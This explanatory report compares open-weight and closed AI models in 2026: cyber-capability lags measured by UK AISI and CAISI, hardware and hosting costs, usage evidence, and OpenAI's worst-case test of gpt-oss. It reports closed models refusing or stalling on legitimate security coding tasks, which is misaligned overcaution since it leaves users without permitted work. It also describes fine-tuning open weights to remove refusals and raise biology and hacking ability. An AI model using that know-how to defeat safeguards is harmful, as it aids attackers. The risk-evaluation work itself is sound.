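
### Cyber capability in 2026

UK AISI has tracked the lag over a longer period, but only for cyber capabilities. In internal tests, it found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the closed frontier. In July 2026, it put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

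The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. The higher figure comes from the ranges. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. In a separate calculation for cyber, CAISI used different tests and also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the four-month figure more credible than either institute's result alone.

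UK AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence, partly because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

The lag matters to UK AISI because it is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a similar capability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. The estimated lag of 4 to 7 months could not account for these jumps because no open model had yet matched them. UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

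CAISI scored models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and awards credit according to how powerful an exploit the model builds from each. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 41%, and GLM-5.2 earned 21%.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights were public and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

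K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same comparison, about three points more than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test mean little. The gap was widest at the top of the scale, where the leading American models gained full control of the target program for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 did so for none.

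The institutes described K3 as "significantly below" the frontier but did not convert this into months. A conversion would have been unreliable because K3's overall cyber rating was based only on ExploitBench and so had a wider margin of error than the others. The security company Irregular placed K3 similarly in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 did markedly better than GLM-5.2 on a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but K3 solved none in a harder set.

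#### GLM-5.3

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test, as results for Z.AI's next model show. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI reported in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws. But it did less well than Western models on other security tests.

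Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.AI. They present GLM-5.3 as marking the arrival of models comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, five months after Anthropic announced that model.

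Epoch AI, which does not compete with Z.AI, estimates a slightly longer lag. It maintains a version of its Capabilities Index that covers only cyber tests. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on this index, matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier.

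That is longer than the average lag of four months that Epoch AI found on its general index for early 2026. A longer lag in cyber would fit The Decoder's suggestion that models trained on a closed model's answers miss the hacking skills that closed services block, but the other evidence doesn't clearly support this. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier in cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch AI also measured a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a skill that closed services have no reason to block.

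#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By December 2026, an open model had reached a level of cyber ability that closed models reached only after the jump in April. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model, on three new cyber ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Moonshot had published the weights in early November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared in June. UK AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" while the ability of models that anyone can download has increased.

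AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on a range called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be chance, so these runs don't show which model is better. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy. By December, Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so K3.1 Pro had matched the frontier as of June.

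Both models used the same agent program and tools. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the testers disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used K3.1 Pro as released, through an online service. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to Andreas Maier's newsletter (2026). If so, K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on the ranges despite the reduction. Attacking a network also takes other skills, such as planning and using stolen passwords, which may be why the reduction did not lower its performance more.

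### DeepSeek V4 Pro by four measures

V4 Pro is a useful test case because four measures of it exist, and they differ by a factor of four.

| Measure | Closed models at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
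| CAISI's tests in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond with its own copy of the model, and it does not claim that DeepSeek inflated its scores. The independent Intelligence Index also gives nearly the same lag as DeepSeek's figures.

Most of the difference comes from which tests each party used. CAISI ran both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, the model that DeepSeek's figures suggest V4 Pro had matched. On several familiar tests the two were indeed close. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems, they scored 74% and 72%, and on the OTIS-AIME mathematics contest 97% and 92%. V4 Pro fell behind on tests that were missing from DeepSeek's report:

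| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% |

DeepSeek could not have trained on PortBench and is unlikely to have seen the semi-private puzzles. But CTF-Archive-Diamond draws on public exercises, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek may also have trained towards the well-known benchmarks.

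The measured lag also depends on the length of the tasks. UK AISI's five-month figure comes from narrow tasks. In a long attack on The Last Ones, a cyber range, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. If UK AISI had tested cyber skill only on this range, it would have reported a lag of more than seven months.

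Converting scores to months can make a moderate difference look dramatic. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 has 999 points and V4 Pro has 800. Estimates of a two-month lag and an eight-month lag differ by roughly those 199 points, which correspond to about three times the odds of solving a task. Such differences mattered less than the months suggest because closed models were improving so quickly. GPT-5.5 came out 11 weeks after Opus 4.6 and scored 261 points more.

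A company that wants a model to answer science questions will probably find the two-month figure more accurate. The eight-month figure is the better guide for long or unfamiliar work, because CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not selected and could not have prepared for. UK AISI's results are the most relevant to defenders, who need to know about hacking in particular.

### Objections to CAISI's method

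CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and when it published its DeepSeek report in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST. Readers might reasonably wonder whether CAISI picks tests on which Chinese models do badly.

CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. This rules out dropping tests because V4 Pro did well on them, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench to check. A better defence is that other testers get similar results. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, and the WeirdML researchers' comparison of 17 benchmarks put open models eight to ten months behind on private tests, a lag at least as long as the one CAISI found. The WeirdML researchers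 are independent of CAISI, whereas UK AISI works with it and so is not a fully independent check.

A more technical objection is that CAISI's agent program and budgets may lower the scores it measures. On questions that need a single answer, CAISI's scores are close to developers' own: it measured 72.6% for R1 on GPQA, where DeepSeek had reported 71.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires the model to work through an agent program, CAISI measured 25.4% for R1, while DeepSeek had reported 49.2%. For gpt-oss, CAISI measured 42.6%, while OpenAI had reported 62.4% for the larger model. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators' and thinks its prompt, agent program and token budget are the likely reasons.

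Testing every model under the same conditions keeps the comparison consistent but may handicap some models more than others. A model will lose more if its developer trained it with a different agent program or if it needs more tokens to reach an answer. Reproducing a GPQA score would not reveal this, because GPQA involves no agent program. UK AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, since it did not try to tune anything for them, and the same is likely true of CAISI's. CAISI did make one such adjustment for GLM-5.2, using a special prompt from Z.AI on the mathematics contests. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

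Reducing a model to one number is also somewhat artificial, because CAISI's formula assumes that a model that is better at one task is better at all of them by the same factor. V4 Pro doesn't fit this assumption, because it beat Opus 4.6 in one mathematics contest but lost badly to it in hacking exercises. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well, and it calculates a separate number for cybersecurity. The published margin of 28 points on either side of V4 Pro's score covers uncertainty within the chosen tests but not the choice of tests, which matters far more.

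For an attacker without special access, the best open model may be closer to the best usable closed one than a capability lag of four to eight months implies. CAISI tested recent closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled to measure the most they could do. That is the right way to compare capability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on, which may refuse to help with an attack, whereas a downloaded model comes without such filters.

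## Running the models oneself: hardware, cost and use

A downloaded model comes without a host's filters, but the user has to supply the hardware to run it. Some open models run on a good laptop, while Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a whole data-centre server of the newest type, or two of an older type. Anyone who wants the strongest open model has to rent or buy such a machine, or pay a hosted service much as they would for a closed model.

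### How much memory the weights need

The memory that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of bits used to store each one, $b$. Eight bits make a byte, so

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

A model with 20 billion parameters needs 20 × 16 / 8 = 40 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and 10 gigabytes at 4 bits. The same sum for two much larger models gives these figures, all in gigabytes:

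| Model | Parameters (billions) | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model the size of gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 1,342 | 671 | 336 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 5,600 | 2,800 | 1,400 |

OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-20b at slightly over 4 bits per parameter, so it runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. R1 needs a server. One with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, enough to hold R1 at 8 bits per parameter with about 450 gigabytes to spare. A server with eight of the older H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, which is slightly too little.

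K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, so hardware guides for K3 should apply to both. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which implies a file of 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the downloaded model at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Part of the difference comes from an extra number that the 4-bit format stores for each block of parameters. Users who found R1 too large at 8 bits could halve its size by quantizing it to 4 bits. K3 is already at about 4 bits, and going much lower tends to reduce quality.

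A model also needs memory for its key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation and grows with the length of the text. Just before K3's weights came out, the guide to running the Moonshot AI model on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, put the minimum memory at 1,680 gigabytes. The guide lists two servers with 16 H200 chips and 2,256 gigabytes in total as a verified set-up, and a Hugging Face user reported success with the same hardware in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips are also enough, although the guide recommends several servers for heavy traffic. Nvidia's own recipes for K3 use more chips, either 32 H200s or 16 newer ones.

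Users can rent the hardware by the hour. On 12 November 2026, the rental company Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300 chips, or nearly $39,000 for a month of continuous use. That was a "spot" price, at which the owner can usually take the machine back at short notice. The older alternative, 32 H100 chips, cost $70.40 an hour.

### Why active parameters set the speed

A mixture-of-experts model has to be held in memory in full, but the chip reads and calculates with only the active parameters for each token. Developers often put both the total and active counts in a model's name. The Japanese software company Classmethod (2026) explains that "35B-A3B" means 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active, and that such a model runs fast for its size.

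For one user at a time, reading the weights from memory is usually the slowest step. That puts a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters} \times b/8}$$

K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so at 4 bits the chip reads 52 gigabytes for each token. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a post on Hugging Face, proposes running the model on an old two-processor AMD server with 16 channels of ordinary DDR4 memory and a graphics card to help. That memory can deliver about 410 gigabytes a second at best, so the server could generate at most about eight tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read. If all 2.8 trillion parameters were active, the same server would need more than three seconds per token. Long prompts would still be slow, because reading a prompt requires a lot of calculation, which ordinary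 processors do much more slowly than graphics chips.

Hosts get far more tokens from the same hardware by processing many customers' requests together. Once a chip has read an expert's weights, it can apply them to every token routed to that expert. K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, so about 56 tokens must be in progress at once for each expert to receive one on average. A busy host always has that many in progress, but one person chatting with the model never does. This is a large part of why tokens from a hosted open model usually cost less than tokens from the same model on a private server.

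### What fits on a consumer graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and, according to Epoch AI, cost less than $2,500.

Epoch AI first worked out which models would fit in a graphics card's memory. It assumed 4-bit quantization at 0.54 bytes per parameter, a key-value cache of 6.6 gibibytes for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 gibibytes for other software. (A gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte.) The previous card, the RTX 4090, has 22.4 gibibytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters only just fits, as it needs 22.2 gibibytes (13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0). The limit for the RTX 5090 was about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI then took the best open models under the limit at each date and fitted a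 straight line to their scores over time. It fitted another line to the scores of the frontier models and measured the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 7.4 |
| Arena votes by users | 12.4 |

For example, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, released in late July 2025, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1, released just under eight months earlier, had scored 52.

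The lag was longest on Arena, where users vote on the answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the first three figures imply. But small models were catching up on Arena too, gaining 125 points a year while the frontier gained 80.

The assumption of 8,000 tokens favors the small models, because reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI calculates that the cache would then need about 15 gibibytes. That would leave room on an RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion parameters, and many of the best models in the study had 30 to 33 billion. Owners can shrink the cache or move part of the model into the computer's ordinary memory, but this reduces speed or quality somewhat. The study left out models that would fit only with these methods, which makes the lag look slightly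 longer than necessary.

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no later edition of this study as of late October 2026. Other evidence from 2026 suggests that small models kept up. The investor Tunguz points out that Qwen3.8-27B, which he runs on a laptop, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point above the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The closed model GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level in about March 2026, so on this index a model that fits on one graphics card was still within a year of the frontier.

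The two open models are probably not equally capable. In *The Desktop Frontier*, presented at an engineering conference, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If the index is right, one already did when Tunguz wrote. Osman may have been too cautious, or he may have had in mind abilities that the index measures poorly. Tunguz says that small models have memorised less and compensate by reasoning more. That works better in mathematics than in recalling facts, and the longer answers take more time and more cache.

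Larger computers show the same trend. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 in May 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, quantized largely to 2 bits). The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. Quantization to 2 bits can make a model much worse, so if the 47 was measured on the original model, the laptop version will score lower.

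*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 local models with frontier models on about a million real chat and reasoning queries. *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the best local model of 2023 matched or beat a frontier model on 23.2% of the queries, and the best of 2025 did so on 71.3%. It also gives a figure of 89% for 2026, but this is an upper bound that assumes the right local model is picked for every query, so it does not continue the trend of the other two. All the queries were single questions with single answers, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks such as rewriting a program, where CAISI and UK AISI found even the largest open models well behind.

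### What hosted models cost

UK AISI compared the cost of open and closed models in its cyber tests, pairing each open model with closed ones of similar ability.

| Test | Open model | Cost | Closed model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2 | $46 | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| Cyber range, 100 million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
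| One task that both models always solve | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| One task that both models always solve | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

These are list prices for the developers' own hosted services, not the cost of self-hosting. The institute ran the open models through other hosts, so it may have paid different prices. The prices per task are the fairer comparison, although V4 Pro's $1.19 run was a weaker attack that got less far in the range than Opus 4.5's.

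V4 Pro's price is so low largely because most of the tokens in a long agent run repeat earlier ones, and a host that has saved its earlier calculations can charge much less for these. In May 2026, according to CAISI, DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million new input tokens and 1.45 cents for a million repeated ones, a discount of more than 99%. Even at the lower rate, 100 million tokens would have cost $1.45, which is more than the figure UK AISI published in July, so DeepSeek had apparently cut its prices again by then. Some companies, including DeepSeek, have since started charging much more at peak hours.

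The saving is smaller when the closed model is cheap. CAISI looked for an American model roughly as capable as V4 Pro and not much more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. On the tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI had found V4 Pro about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI charges much less for its small models than Anthropic does for Opus.

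The most capable open-weight models are only modestly cheaper than closed ones. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's service. According to Willison, OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic charges twice as much for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 led K3.1 Pro by 3 points on one version of the Intelligence Index and by 12 on the next, so whether K3.1 Pro is better value at half the price depends on which version's tests are more like the customer's work.

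LLM Gateway argues in *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* that open weights help most customers by giving them bargaining power, because several hosts can compete to sell the same model, which never happens with closed models. LLM Gateway sells access to many models, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound for a model under the MIT licence. It is weaker for K3, whose licence requires larger hosting businesses to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

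### When a private server pays

At Spheron's price, an hour with eight B300 chips costs as much as 5.4 million output tokens from Moonshot. To break even on output alone, the server would have to generate about 1,500 tokens a second continuously. If a company kept the server running around the clock but used it only eight hours a day, the server would have to generate 4,500 tokens a second during those hours. Long prompts lower the threshold, because Moonshot also charges for input. Only an organisation with many people or agents using the model at once could come close to these rates.

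Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, reaches a similar conclusion. It advises most teams to use a hosted service for K3 and to run smaller open models themselves for frequent, simple work where fast answers matter. One server of the newest kind can hold K3, although Yotta Labs says the model always needs more than one machine. That is true of servers with eight 192-gigabyte chips, because their combined 1,536 gigabytes of memory is slightly too small for the weights.

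Falling prices make buying hardware riskier. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models. If hosted prices kept falling at that rate, a server that just breaks even today would have to do at least five times as much work to break even a year from now. Its owner could get some of the savings by installing more efficient models as they appeared, but would miss those from newer chips or competition between hosts.

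The cost of running small models is easier to work out, because the user often already owns the computer and pays only for electricity. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the same small models still achieved at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, as on local chips. Accuracy per watt on local chips rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

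### Quality, privacy and continuity

Two hosts that run the same weights can deliver different quality. One may quantize the model more heavily, use the wrong settings or cut off long answers. WeirdML's developers suspected errors of this kind when open models did badly on private tests. Moonshot trained K3, for example, to receive its own earlier reasoning at every turn, so a host or app that strips out the reasoning to save tokens is using the model in a way it was not trained for. The vLLM guide also warns that K3 sometimes writes a request to use a tool in a format that its own software can't read, and recommends checking every request and retrying. If a host skips this step, agents will fail for no visible reason.

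Customers can catch some of these faults. CAISI checked its own copy of V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score, and Moonshot publishes a "Kimi Vendor Verifier" for checking outside hosts. But a copy that scores well on short questions may still have trouble with tools or long tasks. People who host a model themselves risk the same faults and have to find them on their own.

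A hosted service also includes things that don't come with the weights. According to the Kimi blog, Moonshot offers K3.1 Pro with a coding program, a research tool and a browser extension, and sells a version that runs two to three times as fast for double the price. Moonshot's customers got the model 12 days before the weights came out. Closed developers offer similar products, and Cloutier and colleagues partly attribute their preference for Claude Fable to the software around it. Someone who downloads K3 can connect it to other agent programs, but has to assemble and maintain the whole system themselves.

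Safeguards on closed services sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Moonshot reports that on its 80-task coding test, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one task and triggered a fallback on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. In another coding test, Fable 5 triggered fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot admits may have lowered the model's score. Moonshot competes with the makers of both models, and most customers do less security work than these tests contain, but the interruptions are a real drawback for security teams.

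Self-hosting still has a clear privacy advantage, although customers of a hosted open model can choose a host whose country and contract they trust. Neither choice changes behavior that the developer trained into the weights, such as agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of these talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

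Self-hosting also makes users less likely to lose a model because its developer retires it or a government cuts off access. Customers who use an open model through a hosting company can switch to another host, but there may be few that offer models the size of K3.

### What downloads, traffic and company reports show

Hugging Face downloads are the easiest measure of use to obtain, but they track capability poorly. Kimi K2 Thinking beat the original R1 on all eight benchmarks in CAISI's comparison. Yet a month after its release, people had downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1 at the same age, and less than a twentieth as often as gpt-oss. Size probably explains much of the difference from gpt-oss, since the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a laptop, but it can't explain the difference from R1, which also needs a server. R1 was world news in January 2025, and many people may have downloaded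 it out of curiosity.

Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are roughly right, one of the most downloaded models of 2025 was rarely used for paid work.

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Hyperstack put a full copy of K3 on each of four servers, so one installation could register as four downloads. Automated systems may also download the same file every time they run. But a host can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, and a company can copy it to all its offices without downloading it from Hugging Face again.

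Hosts, and routers such as OpenRouter that pass requests on to many hosts, can count tokens instead. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice as many as OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March 2026. That is strong evidence that hosted open models have become a large business, but it does not show that they have overtaken OpenAI's, because the two figures are from different months and the one for OpenAI leaves out the ChatGPT app. Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of users or the value of the work, because agents use so many of them. Forty trillion tokens would cover 400,000 runs of the length UK AISI allows in its cyber ranges.

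Evidence about particular companies comes mainly from Congress. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees began an investigation with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). In the Airbnb letter, they quoted the company's chief executive, who had said that Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen in customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). In July, the chairs wrote to DoorDash and acknowledged that Chinese open models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room for customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

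The chairs published their report on 20 November. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) says they found both start-ups and large companies adopting these models, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and proposed barring them from some government-related work. The chairs had reason to make the trend look large, but the companies' reasons for choosing the models are believable because they match the price comparisons. A few well-known examples don't show what share of American companies use Chinese models, or for how much of their work.

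None of these sources measures how much use is self-hosted. Hosts can count only their own traffic, and nobody collects usage data from private servers. A company that says it uses Qwen may run it on its own machines, rent a server for it or buy tokens from a host. The difference matters for misuse as well as for business, because no outside party can monitor a private copy for abuse.

### Which gaps have closed

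The most important change since January 2025 is that the same computer can now run better models. Models that run on a gaming card or a large laptop now match, on many short tasks, what only the best closed services offered a year or less before. Running a model locally always provided privacy and continuity, but users now give up much less quality to get them. The gap between hosted open models and hosted closed ones has also narrowed, at least on familiar tests, and customers can often save money by switching to the open ones.

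Running the best open model privately has become harder. R1 fits on one H200 server, while K3.1 Pro needs two and uses nearly three times as many active parameters for each token. A large company, a university or a government can afford that, and anyone with enough money can rent the hardware for an afternoon. For steady use, though, most people will reach the strongest open models through a host, which can see their prompts and refuse service. The models that individuals can easily run on their own machines are smaller, contain less knowledge, and have been tested on long tasks by few evaluators.

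## Experiments on safeguards in downloadable models

When people run their own copies of an open-weight model, the developer cannot monitor their use, apply classifiers, ban their accounts, or fix or withdraw those copies. Hosts can restore some of these safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. But someone who runs a model privately for a harmful purpose has no reason to use such a tool.

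Once a model has been downloaded, the only protections left are those in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can undo trained refusals. Developers have therefore tried to find out before release how dangerous an attacker could make a model, or to keep dangerous material out of its training data so that it has less harmful knowledge for an attacker to extract.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

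Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures the wrong model, because a determined attacker would modify the released version first. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

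OpenAI researchers modified a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b so that it refused almost nothing and still did about as well as before on general science questions. They trained one version further for biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another for hacking, on 264 practice exercises. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

In biology, they compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Of the four internal tests, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on three. On four more tests, run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528.

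The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a margin too small to mean much. But both it and the ordinary gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures that scientists had written out for the study and that were not online. Neither matched human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures.

Some of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing. On a set of long written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

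The hacking version improved much less. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's, according to OpenAI's model card. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated networks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures were general ones, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

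### The case for releasing it

OpenAI's decision rested partly on an absolute standard. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below it in both biology and hacking. (OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology as a precaution.)

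The other consideration was marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of dangerous capability, but they do not think it significantly advanced what open models could do.

This second argument became stronger while the testing was under way. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the most capable open model, and found gpt-oss generally ahead. Alibaba and Moonshot then released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which OpenAI's follow-up tests found to be competitive with gpt-oss. So gpt-oss looked safer to release in August partly because two rivals had released strong models in July. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could bring open models to the High level even if no single release looks like a large step.

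If anything, the comparison with other open models overstated gpt-oss's relative risk, because the researchers did not give the other models the same hostile training. Those models could probably have scored higher with it, so the claim about marginal risk is fairly safe. The claim about absolute risk is less secure, because a better attack could only have raised gpt-oss's scores. The researchers say their attack may have fallen short because their training data was fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

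### What outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them a draft, some unpublished details and a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Some of the resulting changes were substantial, such as the addition of the laboratory test with unpublished procedures.

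One urgent recommendation that OpenAI did not adopt was to use stronger agent software in all the tests. It had done so in some of them and expected a full rerun to add little. That may be right, but the recommendation addressed a weakness the researchers had admitted, and testing with a weaker attack can understate the worst case. OpenAI also chose the reviewers and wrote the published summary of their advice, so the summary is limited evidence of what independent critics thought.

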